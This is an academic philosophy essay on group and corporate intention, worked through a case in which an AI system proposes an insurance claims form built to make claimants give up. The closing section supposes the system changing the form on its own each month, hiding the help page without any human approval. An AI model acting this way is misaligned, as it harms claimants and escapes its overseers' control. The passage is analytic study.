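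In variant D, the director accepts a plan that others have been following for months. Shapiro discusses the masons who laid the first foundation bricks of the cathedral of Saint John the Divine in the late nineteenth century. They took part in the same project as the masons working on it now, although the two groups never worked together. The director likewise joins a project already under way. But the director who signs in March did not take part in what happened in January, just as a mason who joins late did not lay the first bricks.

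### Commitments made in the open

The director's private aims matter much less on Margaret Gilbert's account in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022). She holds that people have a collective goal if they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", which roughly means acting together as a single person with that goal would. In the basic case, they become jointly committed by openly expressing that they are ready to be.

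In Gilbert's example, Marta and José have agreed to walk to the bank. Marta privately plans to start a quarrel halfway so that they will turn back, and José plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert thinks getting to the bank is still their collective goal, even though neither has it as a personal goal.

If that is right, there may be no difference between A and B, because both directors sign the same proposal in front of the same colleagues. If its stated purpose is to save 5 million, and everyone at the meeting knows that 4 million of this will come from claimants giving up, a director who signs without comment has probably expressed readiness to pursue the whole 5 million with the others. To avoid this, the director in A would have to say that he or she wants only cleaner files, for instance by approving the form on condition that the company pays for a helpline. In this respect Gilbert's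 account fits Anscombe's complaint about people who try to change what they are doing by making a little speech to themselves.

One person's decision can also create a joint commitment. In an example from *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility* (Gilbert, 2011), Jim tells Jack, "You decide where we go from here", and Jack agrees. When Jack later says they will stop in five minutes, he commits them both. A larger group might authorize a leader, whom Gilbert calls Rex, to set its goals and choose who carries them out. Some members may not know that Rex has set a particular goal. If the insurer's staff have accepted the director's authority in this way, the signature commits all of them to the form, including a clerk who is on holiday.

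Gilbert doesn't think a group's guilt makes each member guilty. The clerk, for example, may have had no way of knowing about the forecast. She might still feel bad about what "we" did, and Gilbert thinks this can make sense even for someone who did nothing wrong.

On Gilbert's account, it is harder to count the AI system as sharing an intention. She holds that people who act together owe it to each other to do their parts. Any of them has the standing to rebuke one who stops, and normally nobody can drop out without fault unless the others agree. If the director withdrew the form in March, the finance director might well have grounds for complaint, but it would be strange to think that the AI system did too, or that the director needed its consent. So the director and the system are not jointly committed, however closely they worked on the proposal.

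In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) objects that the agreement between Marta and José may create obligations without creating a shared intention of the kind he has in mind. Neither of them intends that they reach the bank, and their actual intentions would explain why they fail to get there. Bratman seems right if we talk about intentions to explain what people do. He also thinks that people can act together without owing each other anything. For example, admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, could play in a string quartet while insisting that they have no obligations to one another.

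But claimants might care less about what the managers privately hoped for than about what they had jointly committed to do. If everyone at the meeting wanted only cleaner files but nobody said so, the company would still have pursued the savings.

### Doing one's part

Christopher Kutz requires less than Bratman. In Shapiro's summary, each person needs only a participatory intention, which is an intention to contribute to the joint activity. The director in A and the operations manager both intend to contribute to introducing the form, and even the director in C intends to contribute to running the department. None of these is an intention to contribute to driving claimants away, which the director in B does have.

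Shapiro thinks that even Kutz requires too much, because Baker knows he is contributing to painting the house but intends only to scrape it and collect his money. This objection is stronger for the clerks than for the director. A clerk can log returned forms all day without thinking about what they are for, but it is hard to see how someone could approve a new procedure, even one they hadn't read, without meaning to contribute to the department's work.

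The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela started from a similar idea. In a 1988 paper, he and Kaarlo Miller proposed that members of a group have the right kind of intention if they intend to do their part, believe that the conditions for success hold, and believe that the members mutually believe this. Searle replied with the example of a class of business school graduates who have learned that everyone benefits when people pursue their self-interest. Each tries to get rich and regards this as doing their part to help humanity. They seem to meet the conditions, but they aren't helping humanity together. Similarly, if a company's claims director and finance director each pursue their own department's target, trusting that the results will add up to what is best for the company, they needn't share an intention to bring that about.

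In later work, Tuomela required that people who intend something as a group act for a reason that belongs to the group and that they all share. A claims director who cares only about the files and a finance director who cares only about the savings would not meet this requirement unless they also shared a reason, such as carrying out the company's policy. This seems too strict for organizations, where people can often agree on a plan because they don't need to have the same reasons for it.

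Tuomela's distinction between operative members of a group and the rest is more helpful. Operative members have the authority to decide for the group, and the other members tacitly accept their decisions, or at least ought to. The claims director is an operative member for claims procedures, while the clerks accept those procedures largely by going along with them. So the director in A can't say, as a clerk could, "I only went along with it," because deciding is the director's job. If the operative members have adopted the plan for its savings, the director has helped adopt it, though without personally aiming at the losses.

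The director in C is harder to classify, having the position of an operative member but behaving like a non-operative one by leaving the decision to the system and going along with it. The clerks go along because they assume the director has decided, so everyone has accepted the form even though nobody with authority has formed a view of it.

### When one person's act counts as the group's

In *Proxy Agency*, Kirk Ludwig (2017) examines how one person's act can count as a group's act. A company announces something when its spokesperson reads out a statement, and it files for bankruptcy when its lawyers submit the right papers. The person's act counts as the group's only if the group has authorized that person, directly or through a chain of other people, and the people the group deals with recognize the arrangement. Members who join later accept the arrangement by joining, much as people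 accept a contract without reading the fine print.

The claims director is a proxy in this sense. In every variant, the director's signature counts as the insurer introducing the form, because the director's reasons do not affect whether the act is official.

Ludwig doesn't conclude that a group's members intend what its proxy does. Suppose a club asks its president to hire some office staff, and the president hires John Smith and Mary Jones. The club has hired them, but its members never shared an intention to hire those two in particular, so the club intentionally hired staff without intentionally hiring Smith and Jones. Similarly, the insurer's people may share an intention that someone manage claims procedures without sharing an intention to introduce this form, let alone an intention that 2,000 claimants give up. In B, the director intends the losses and acts in the company's name, but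 the other members may still not intend them.

Carrying out a party's plans doesn't by itself make someone that party's proxy. Ludwig contrasts proxies with a court-appointed guardian of a child's property. The guardian acts in the child's name, but the child has authorized nobody, so we don't say that the child buys and sells the property. The AI system hasn't authorized the director either, so a director who signs its proposal is acting for the insurer, not for the system.

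The system seems more like the director's proxy, especially in C, though it may not qualify as one. If I give someone a power of attorney over my investments, I buy whatever shares they choose. According to Ludwig, I intentionally handle my investments through them, but I don't intentionally buy those particular shares. The director in C might say the same about the form. But on Ludwig's account a proxy has to accept the role, and it is doubtful whether the system can. The insurer has also given the director the job of approving changes, and may not have allowed the director to delegate it.

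Counting an act as the group's also does not settle how to divide the blame. Garcia-Godinez argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to when proxies and the people they act for are responsible for acts done by proxy.

### If the AI system is only a tool

A tool cannot qualify as a party under any of these accounts. Bratman requires a party to have intentions that respond to other people's. Gilbert requires it to express its readiness to be committed, and Kutz and Tuomela require it to intend to do its part. Shapiro requires only acceptance, but accepting a plan is still a way of committing oneself. None of the accounts requires a party to be glad about the result.

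If the system is a tool, like a spreadsheet, only the humans can be parties to a shared intention. For Gilbert this changes nothing, since the system was never a party. For Bratman it removes one possible holder of the intention that claimants give up. In A, there may then be no one with this intention. The analysts who set the system to work wanted savings and had never heard of the form, the director wanted the form for the files, and the clerks wanted to finish the day's work. In B, the director has the intention, but shares it only if another human also has it and each knows that the other does.

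On Shapiro's account, the answer depends on who designed the plan. The analysts used the system but only asked for savings, and the director only approved the form it produced, so neither clearly designed the form in the way that an architect using drafting software designs a building. If the director counts as the designer, the form is part of a plan for cleaner files in A and a plan for getting rid of claimants in B, although the clerks do the same work in both. If the analysts count as the designers, it is part of a plan to save money in both. It seems more accurate to say that the analysts and the director designed it between them, since the analysts determined what the system would look for and the director made its output something for the staff to follow. If so, the director's indifference to the savings in A doesn't by itself make them irrelevant to the plan.

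Treating the system as a tool makes the most difference in C. When my broker picks my shares, the broker at least buys them intentionally, but if the system is not an agent, nobody in C has the broker's role. The director introduced the form without knowing what it would do, and the staff put it into use on the assumption that somebody had checked it. Together they introduced a form that makes 2,000 claimants give up, possibly without any of them intending that result, alone or with anyone else.

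## How an organization's procedures turn a signature into an intention

Even if nobody at the insurer intends claimants to give up, the insurer might. It can evidently have properties that its employees lack, such as owning its buildings and owing its debts. But these are legal relations, whereas an intention seems to be a state of mind. Anyone who thinks a company can intend something therefore has to explain what takes the place of a mind, and most philosophers who have tried point to the company's decision procedure.

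### A chart, some rules and a policy

The philosopher Peter French started much of the modern debate with "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979). He held that a company is responsible for an event only if the event resulted from something the company did intentionally. He argued that companies can meet this condition because each has an internal decision structure. In *会社道徳主体性（corporate moral agency）をめぐる論争*, a Japanese study of the debate, 後藤 (Goto) describes this structure as a chart and a set of rules for recognizing the company's decisions. The chart shows who holds which position and who reports to whom. Some of the rules are procedural, such as a rule that a decision at one level needs approval from the level above. Others concern policy and require a decision to fit the company's basic beliefs about its goals.

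*Corporate Moral Agency*, a set of lecture slides on French's article, compares the chart to a list of chess pieces and the rules to the moves each piece may make. The insurer's claims director is one of the pieces, and approving changes to claims procedures is one of the director's moves. This makes the signature count as the insurer's act, much as it does on Ludwig's account of proxies. French appeals to policy to show that the act is also intentional. If an act follows the procedure and carries out established policy, the company did it for its own reasons, and one can describe the act as "caused by a corporate desire coupled with a corporate belief".

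French's example is Gulf Oil's decision to join a uranium cartel. Suppose three executives had the authority to decide and all voted in favour. The same event can then be truly described as the executives voting yes and as Gulf deciding to join. Gulf could not have decided to stay out if all three had voted to go in, but its reasons for joining can differ from theirs. If one executive voted yes because of a bribe, the bribe explains that vote but not what Gulf intended. French thinks Gulf still joined for a reason of its own, as long as joining fitted a general policy such as increasing profits.

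By the same reasoning, A and B do not differ at the level of the company. If the insurer's policy is to spend less on claims, then it introduced the form for that purpose, whether the director signed for the files, for a bonus or to clear the queue. A company could therefore intend a result that nobody who acted for it intended.

Much then depends on the policy. Goto points out that French leaves open who forms it and how. French looks for the company's intention in documents such as its charter, policies, mission statement and annual report, and accepts that this intention may differ even from what top management intends. These documents can easily conflict. An insurer probably has one policy of cutting costs and another of paying valid claims promptly, and the form carries out the first by hindering the second.

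### Can a company act against its own policy?

A second set of slides, also titled *Corporate Moral Agency*, presents the philosopher John Danley's objections, including that French's theory would make it impossible for a company to break the law. Charters normally allow only lawful business, so if the charter helps to define which acts are the company's, an illegal act would never be one of them. Similarly, an insurer whose handbook promises to pay every valid claim could argue that the form was never really its own act, and it would be strange if the handbook let the company escape blame.

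French could reply that a company's policy is what it actually pursues, not what the handbook says. But Danley also objects that official charts do not reflect how companies really make decisions, and that a chart redrawn to match practice would no longer provide a standard for distinguishing the company's decisions from whatever else its employees do.

This matters in Variant C, where an AI system does the planning and the director decides, according to the official chart. If the director has signed every proposal for two years without reading one, an accurate chart would show the system deciding and the director only signing. Going by the official chart, the insurer has decided something that nobody with authority considered, but it is hard to see what the signature adds if we go by the accurate chart.

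Danley also thought French was equivocating on the word "intend". He argued that companies intend things in a very different sense from people, and that if we accept that sense, we may have to say that plants and chess computers have intentions too. He preferred to compare a company to a machine that a few people control for the benefit of a few, and to focus on its designers and operators.

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez accepted more of French's account. As Goto explains, Velasquez agreed that a company's acts are more than what its members do, because social rules must also make those acts count as the company's. But he held that an agent deserves blame only for an act it planned in its own mind and carried out by moving its own body. Axeman, who sides with Velasquez against French, calls this a "mind-body unity" in *The Duo-Dimensionality of Corporate Responsibility* (1990). A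 policy cannot supply this unity, because some people write the policy and others choose whether to follow it.

In later work, Velasquez compared a company's intentions to those of toy soldiers. One child says his soldier thinks the other child's soldier is the enemy, and both children move their soldiers accordingly. A chief executive who has a committee write down the company's beliefs is doing much the same thing. The comparison seems right about mission statements but is less convincing about decisions, because people at a company often have to find out what it has decided rather than make it up, and the result may surprise everyone who took part.

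French revised his theory in the mid-1990s in ways that answer some of this. He began to call companies "actors" instead of "persons", because resembling a human being has no bearing on whether something can act. He also gave up the idea that an intention is a desire combined with a belief, because he now thought it would make a company's intentions either metaphors or really the intentions of human beings. He turned to Bratman's account of intentions as parts of plans, since companies make plans, revise them and fit them together.

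This weakens the charge of equivocation, because people and companies can have plans in much the same sense. But Velasquez can still reply that people make the plans, and it does not answer Danley's point about illegal acts. Goto adds that Bratman never meant plans to replace desires and beliefs. In Bratman's view, plans organize how we weigh the reasons that desires and beliefs give us, so an agent with only plans would have no reasons to weigh.

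### Intentions without an agreed reason

In his theory of institutions, set out in *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022), Bratman accepts that an institution may have very little to weigh. Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, explains how Bratman builds the theory from individuals and their shared intentions. Bratman borrows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea that a social rule exists when people regularly behave in a certain way and treat this as a standard for themselves and others. Some social rules are procedures for settling problems. At the insurer, changes to claims handling go to the director, and people regard what the director approves as settled. If the outcome of such a procedure favours an action, Bratman says, the institution intends that action.

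Strictly, the decision must also fit with the institution's other decisions, or some authorized way of settling conflicts must permit it. It must shape what people go on to think and do, and members can't disagree too much about the relevant facts or how to carry it out. If the director signed the form but everyone kept using the old procedure, the insurer would not intend to introduce the new one.

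Not everyone has to support the procedure. In a review of the book, *Shared and Institutional Agency*, Roth (2023) describes a kernel of people who share a policy of following the rule and a penumbra of others who comply for their own reasons. The penumbra can include Shapiro's alienated workers, such as a clerk who sends out the form only to get paid. The insurer's intention does not depend on the clerk having a matching intention.

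Bratman thinks such a decision should be called an intention because it plays the same roles in an institution as an intention does in a person's planning. For instance, it leads the insurer's people to print the forms and train the staff, and it rules out abolishing paper forms in the same year.

An organization can intend something without having a reason for it that the institution as a whole accepts. In Bratman's example, a medical supply company intends to send supplies to a certain country. Some of its people want to relieve suffering, while others want to keep promises to donors, comply with the law or support the local government. The company still intends to send the supplies, and it may not need to choose between these reasons.

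Roth doubts that playing the right role is enough to make something an intention. Within a person's mind, the role may be what distinguishes an intention from a belief or a wish, but it doesn't follow that anything playing a similar role in a community is a mental state. A person's intention also has a background of other attitudes that lets us see why the action made sense to them. Bratman replies that institutions have such a background, spread across the minds of the people taking part. Roth points out that those people may have incompatible reasons, in which case the background provides no single point of view from which the action makes sense. Bratman accepts that this is true of institutions but doesn't consider it a fault in the theory.

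In the claims-form case, we can say that the insurer intends the form even if we don't know why. But whether it also intends claimants to give up depends on the form's purpose, which determines whether their giving up is a means or a side effect. If the insurer has no purpose for the form, the question has no answer.

### When the decision states its purpose

Bratman allows that a procedure can also produce a decision that includes an aim. The medical company might decide to send supplies *in order to relieve suffering*. Its later actions must then respond to that aim, so if the supplies were ending up in a warehouse, the company would have to do something about it. An insurer that introduced the form in order to get cleaner files could accept a helpline, while one that introduced it in order to save 5 million would have to resist one, like the directors in A and B.

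Brown argues that a stated aim is neither necessary nor sufficient for an institution to act for that aim. To show that it isn't necessary, she imagines two companies that adopt the same green policy without recording why. One always puts profit first, while the other has often accepted lower returns to protect the environment. Plausibly, only the second adopts the policy for the environment's sake and deserves praise for it.

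To show that a stated aim isn't sufficient, Brown describes an oil company that decides to reduce its activity in a river delta "in order to safeguard birdlife". The company cares only about profit, but customers and investors like companies that protect birds. Bratman's requirement of responsiveness doesn't distinguish this company from one that loves birds, because green investors may check on the birds. The company then has to make sure that the policy works, and will respond to bad news about the birds just as the other company would.

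An insurer could do the same with "to improve the quality of claims files". If a regulator inspects the files, the insurer will monitor their quality and correct the form when it produces errors, even if its aim was always the savings. Its attitude to dropouts and its past spending on cleaner files would reveal more than its attitude to the files, as with the director in A.

This is a strong objection to inferring a company's aims from its minutes, but it is less clear what should replace them. Brown relies on what we would naturally say about each company, and a firm's record may support more than one conclusion about its aims. She suggests that philosophers explore theories that attribute plans directly to institutions instead of building them from individuals' plans, but such theories would also have to explain what makes one reason the institution's real reason.

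### A vote with two rejected reasons

Suppose the insurer changes its rules so that a board of three approves new forms by majority vote. Member 1 thinks cleaner files justify the form, but saving money when people drop out doesn't justify it at all. Member 2 thinks the savings justify it but cleaner files don't. Member 3 accepts neither reason. All three agree that the company should introduce the form if and only if at least one reason is good enough.

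| | Cleaner files justify it | Savings from dropouts justify it | Introduce the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Member 3 | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The board approves the form by two votes to one but rejects each of the two reasons for approving it by the same margin. Although each member's views are consistent, a person who held all three majority opinions would contradict themselves.

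In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) gives a version with "and" in place of "or". Three people vote on whether *p*, whether *q*, and whether both. A and B accept *p*, and B and C accept *q*, but only B accepts both, so the majority accepts each claim separately and rejects the two together. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group that follows its members' majority view on every issue can't be sure that its views will be consistent. In 2002, he and Christian List published an early theorem showing that, roughly, any procedure, not just majority voting, can produce inconsistent views if it settles the group's view on each issue just from the members' views on that issue.

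Pettit's remedy is a straw vote. The group votes on each issue in turn and checks the result against its earlier votes. If the votes conflict, the members discuss which one to give up. Our board would find the conflict when it voted for the form. It could drop the form, which a majority wants, or adopt one of the reasons, which a majority rejects. Either way, the board would hold a view that most of its members don't. This is what Pettit means when he says a group has to make up its own mind. If the members won't give up any of the conflicting votes, the group has failed as an agent, at least on this matter.

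The result matters for the insurer's intention because the form's purpose depends on how the board resolves the conflict. The dropouts may be a side effect if the board adopts cleaner files as its reason, but they are a means of saving money if it adopts the savings. Even if the chair presents this choice as tidying up the minutes, the board is being asked to decide the company's aim.

Real boards often avoid the contradiction by voting only on the proposal. Bratman would say the insurer intends the form on that basis, just as the medical company intends to send its supplies. Pettit requires more for a group to be an agent. It must have goals that it pursues in varying circumstances, based on how it takes things to be. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, similarly defines an agent as having states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. Pettit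 contrasts a group agent with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft.

The insurer is far better organized than the people on the beach and has standing procedures for dealing with new situations, but we still can't infer from the vote on the form what the board would do about a helpline. Suppose member 3, who still dislikes the form, proposes a helpline. Member 1 doesn't object, because the form would still produce cleaner files, so the helpline passes by two votes to one. But once claimants stop giving up, member 2 has no reason to keep the form, and members 2 and 3 can vote to abolish it.

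If member 1 foresees this, they can save the form only by voting against the helpline. The helpline then fails by two votes to one, although only one member wants anyone to give up. To an outsider, the insurer appears to have introduced an obstacle and then refused to help people past it. The insurer also meets one of Bratman's conditions for intending the dropouts, since it rejects an option because that option would prevent them. Like Kamm's host, member 1 relies on an effect without aiming at it, but voting to keep an obstacle in place is much closer to aiming at the effect than merely accepting a forecast is.

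### Adding up the members' reasons

Brown considers a rule on which an institution acts for a reason if enough of the relevant members support the action for that reason. She asks why the threshold should be 70% and not 71%, when the choice may decide whether the institution is to blame. On the insurer's board, no reason had the support of more than one in three members, so any higher threshold would mean that the company introduced the form for no reason.

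That isn't always a sensible result. Brown discusses an example of Jennifer Lackey's in which 60 museum guards all believe that one of the guards is planning a theft. Twenty suspect Albert, another twenty suspect Bernard, and the rest suspect Cecil, all on good grounds. No suspicion has majority support, but the group seems justified in believing that some guard is planning a theft.

Lackey's guards have compatible grounds, since the twenty who suspect Albert can accept that there is evidence against Bernard. But Members 1 and 2 on the board each think the other's reason is bad. It would be odd to defend the board's decision by citing two reasons that it would have voted down.

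Another rule would attribute to the institution every reason for which any member plays a part in the action. The insurer would then have introduced the form both for cleaner files and for the savings. Brown objects that this rule is too broad, because it makes every member's reasons the institution's reasons. If a claims director acted out of a grudge, that grudge would count as one of the company's reasons. The bribed executive's reason at Gulf Oil would likewise count as Gulf's, though French was surely right to exclude it.

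### Going along with it

Procedures need people to follow them, and Pettit argues that human beings can form a group agent only if they acquiesce in the roles the organization gives them and let others play theirs. This acquiescence must be intentional, but it need not be voluntary. Ants, by contrast, can form a colony that pursues goals without any ant having a say.

Pettit, like Bratman in the case of the runner's sneakers, allows that someone can bring about a foreseen consequence intentionally without wanting it. He calls this a weaker sense of "intentionally", and it is enough for acquiescence. Members of a group agent must at least foresee that following instructions will contribute to what the group does.

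In one sense, people act voluntarily only if they have an acceptable alternative. In another, they do so if they act willingly. A worker who takes a badly paid job because the alternative is starvation may not act voluntarily in either sense, but still does the job knowingly. For Pettit, that is enough to be part of the company.

So a claims director's signature can still make the form the insurer's decision, even if the director signs because the chief executive has threatened to dismiss anyone who refuses. The threat may reduce the director's blame, but it does not invalidate the procedure. The director in C also acquiesces intentionally. According to Pettit, members need not understand the organization's workings well, as long as they accept that they are contributing to them.

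### What the insurer knew

If Pettit's weaker sense also applies to companies, the insurer may intentionally make claimants give up even if it only foresees that they will. In A and B, the person who decides for the insurer has read the forecast. In C, nobody with authority has read it, so it is unclear whether the company foresees what the forecast in its files predicts.

Brown denies that an institution has whatever evidence any of its members has. Suppose a professor is harassing a colleague and only the two of them know. Their department has excellent complaint procedures, but the colleague has chosen not to use them. It seems wrong to say that the department has evidence of harassment and is doing nothing. It also seems wrong to say that an institution's evidence is whatever its procedures admit, because an oil company could then exclude inconvenient climate science from its evidence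 by refusing to consider it.

The forecast in C falls between these examples. Unlike the harassment, it went through the proper channel and reached the person whose job was to consider it. But many philosophers hold that having a piece of evidence requires believing it, and it is hard to find anything at the insurer that amounts to believing the forecast. An analyst may have read it, but on Brown's view that would not be enough for the company to believe it.

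We may not need to settle this to assign blame. List holds that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgments and act on them, has the freedom and control it needs to choose, and has the relevant information *or reasonable access to it*. The insurer had the forecast in its own files, so if it is an agent, it can be responsible for the dropouts in C even if it didn't foresee them.

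List recalls the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List believes that companies can be responsible in their own right, but thinks some people are wrong to treat such cases as proof that they must be. Unfortunately, there may sometimes be nobody to blame, so one must first show that the company meets the conditions for responsibility.

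### Is it the insurer that decides?

In *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency* (*Law and Philosophy*), Strudler (2023) concedes that groups can have intentions but denies that large corporations ever do. He once defended the opposite view with a colleague, William Laufer, and says he has failed to change Laufer's mind.

His main example is Volkswagen, where managers and engineers fitted diesel cars with devices that cheated emissions tests. If "Volkswagen" means its management, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming the managers. If it means everyone who works there, we have to explain how the people who install windscreens and serve lunch are connected to a fraud that the company hid from them.

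Strudler finds no such connection in the theories he examines. He reads Pettit as assuming that employees commit themselves to what their leaders decide, but an electrician commits herself only to doing electrical work. Someone who works at a weapons factory because they badly need the wages may spend the weekend protesting against it. French's chart doesn't supply the connection either, because anybody can draw one. Strudler imagines a chart that lists himself, the reader and Boris Johnson as an organization whose policies permit him to commit crimes. If he then sprays graffiti on Pasadena City Hall, the reader and Johnson have not done it with him.

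Strudler objects to Bratman's theory with the example of Gustav, who trims Volkswagen's trees first as an employee and later as an outside contractor. In both jobs, Gustav deals with the same offices and follows the same instructions. If following instructions for pay makes a seat installer part of the corporate agent, it seems to make the contractor part of it too. Strudler thinks Bratman's theory identifies groups of managers and the people they enlist, perhaps several such groups in one firm. He concludes that we should stop prosecuting corporations for crimes.

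He also compares the workforce to a ship's captive crew, who are scrubbing the deck when three pirates turn the ship south. The claims clerks post the forms and close the files, so they are more like a crew who row south without knowing where they are going. Rowing still doesn't give them a part in choosing the direction, so Strudler is probably right that the clerks don't help to form the intention.

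The intention may still be the insurer's. My decisions are mine even though most of my body has no part in making them. A defender of corporate agency can likewise say that the director or the board decides for the insurer, and that the clerks aren't part of the agent that decides. Blaming the company after blaming its managers isn't always redundant, either. The managers may all have left by the time the claimants sue, while the form remains in use. In the case of the board of three, the company came to protect an aim that no majority of the board held.

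### The form, the dropouts, both or neither

The theories that allow the insurer to have intentions differ on whether its policy, the content of its decision or its later conduct matters. Under all of them, the director's private reason alone does not separate A from B.

| Account | Does the insurer intend the form? | Does it intend the dropouts? |
|---|---|---|
| French | Yes, if the form fits its policy | Yes, if the policy is to cut what it pays out |
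| Bratman | Yes, once the decision takes hold | Only if the decision has the savings as a built-in aim |
| List and Pettit | Yes, if its attitudes are consistent | Only if it adopts the savings as its reason |
| Danley and Velasquez | No, only people can | No |
| Strudler | No, though a group of managers may | No, though a group of managers may |

French's theory most readily gives the answer "both". A policy of cutting costs provides the desire, and the forecast provides the belief that dropouts will bring in 4 of the 5 million. This makes the dropouts a means of saving money, even if the director cared only about the files. The answer is less certain in C, because it is doubtful that an unread forecast gives the insurer a belief.

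On Bratman's account, what the insurer intends depends on exactly what the director approved. If the decision is "introduce the form", the insurer intends the form, and nothing in the decision makes the dropouts its aim. If it is "save 5 million by introducing the form", the insurer intends both the form and the dropouts, since the forecast offers no other way to save that much. A signature on a proposal with a forecast attached could mean either. To tell which, one would have to see what the staff treat as settled, for instance whether anyone gets into trouble when the savings fall short.

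The date of the intention in D also depends on the insurer's actual practice, because Bratman's procedures are the ones people follow and regard as the standard. If the insurer's staff treat the director's approval as necessary, the company did not intend the form until March. But if everyone treats the system's proposals as settled when they arrive and the signature as paperwork, the company may have intended the form since January, even if its rulebook requires the director's approval.

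On Pettit's account, someone with the authority to speak for a group creates its attitudes rather than reporting them. A director in A who announces that the insurer is introducing the form for the sake of its files might therefore make that the insurer's purpose. This power has limits, because Pettit also says that we have to attribute unspoken attitudes to a group to make sense of what it does. If the insurer turns down every proposal for a helpline, the announcement stops being believable. A board that rejects both reasons and keeps the form has not yet given the insurer a coherent purpose.

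A company could exploit this to avoid intending harm by having its directors approve proposals without ever recording a reason. On Bratman's theory, its decisions would then have no built-in aims. Brown's two green companies suggest a response. Neither recorded a reason, but we could still tell them apart by what they had given up in the past. Similarly, if an insurer's minutes didn't mention dropouts, we could look at what it did each time it learned that people were abandoning valid claims.

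## When the aim comes from the AI system

In variant A, nobody who handles the form wants claimants to give up. The director signs it to get cleaner files, and the clerks follow instructions. But the AI system was maximizing savings, and under the formal test for such a system, the dropouts were its means of achieving them. If anything at the insurer was aiming at the dropouts, it was the system. The question is whether that aim can become the insurer's when the person who signs doesn't share it.

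The system may be part of the insurer, in which case its aim was the insurer's from the start. Or the insurer may take on the aim only if the director approves the system's reasoning as well as the form. Or perhaps the aim is nobody's, and the director approved only the form.

### Whether the system has aims

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) applies the same test of agency to AI systems as to companies. The claims system plausibly represents the world and has goals, since it estimates how many people will finish a form and ranks forms by how much they save. It is less clear that the system can act on those representations and goals, because it only makes proposals. However, we would still say that a consultant acts, even when the client makes the final decision.

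In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) says the main evidence that something is an agent is that we can't explain its behaviour well without treating it as one. List takes this as evidence of a real capacity, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further and says that anything we can usefully predict by treating it as an agent is an agent by definition.

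Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots" that produce statistically likely text and may tell different users different things. List, following Levinstein and Herrmann, replies that an accurate internal map of the world might help a system predict text better, so training could produce something like beliefs as a by-product. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, similarly argue that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation.

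This is evidence about beliefs, but goals are harder to establish. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can infer an animal's beliefs from its behavior because we have a good idea of what it wants, such as food, whereas researchers are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed.

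*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether the preferences that models report also motivate them. Seven models chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of one nationality or another. Their choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some choices predicted about 94% of the others. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They were told that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes near the top of that model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom.

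The models did not try harder for higher-ranked outcomes, whereas a person who cared about the outcomes presumably would. Other language models, judging the pieces blind, preferred the one written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When the prompt simply urged a model to do its best, the judges preferred the result to a piece written without the urging 76.8% of the time. The promised outcomes did have some effect, because the models wrote worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful.

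The experiment covered only writing tasks and one way of measuring preferences, so it doesn't show that language models have no goals. But it suggests that we should look first at what people told the claims system to do if we want to know what it was aiming at. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that AI systems can find their own sub-goals, but only to serve goals that people set. Popa imagines an app that monitors mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. The overestimate makes sense only because the app's designers wanted people to seek help. Likewise, the dropouts make sense only because the insurer's analysts asked for savings, and the system found a way to produce them.

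Other philosophers doubt that a language model aims at anything. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, compares its output to a thermometer reading, which is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. A wrong reading means that the thermometer is malfunctioning, not that it has made a mistake. For Keshet, a model that samples likely words doesn't commit itself to any of them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the words don't even have literal meanings, because literal meaning requires intentions that the models lack.

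*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) raises a difficulty for such views. Much of what a model writes could inherit its meaning from human texts, as a photocopy does. But models also seem to refer to things that no earlier text referred to, and this would be easier to explain if the models had intentions.

We may not need to settle this for the claims-form case. A plan can contain means even if its source wants nothing. In a bread recipe, the yeast is there to make the dough rise, even if the author is dead or a computer generated the recipe. In that limited sense, the dropouts are a means in the system's plan, whatever happens inside the system.

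### The system as part of the insurer

List suggests we can think of a company as an AI system that runs on people instead of electronics, and expects new technology to blur the boundary between the two. If so, it is hard to see why all of a company's attitudes must be in human heads. An insurer may set its prices with a model that no employee could work through by hand, and we still say it charges young drivers more because it expects them to crash more often.

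But an aim can exist inside a company without being the company's aim, as with the bribed executive at Gulf Oil. Some parts of an organization may contribute no aims. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes AI systems as an organization's "muscles, sinews and ligaments", which extend what its people can do while responsibility stays with the people.

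Another problem is that, if the system's aim were automatically the insurer's, the insurer would have had it before the director opened the file, even if the director then refused to sign. It would be odd to say that an insurer that rejected the form at noon had intended all morning to drive away 2,000 claimants. At most, it had been considering a plan that would do so.

This answer is much stronger if the system keeps control of the form after the director approves it. Suppose the approval also lets the system change the form every month. More people than expected complete it in May, so the system adds a question in June. In July it moves the help page to where fewer people will find it. Neither change makes the files any cleaner, and nobody at the company has to approve them.

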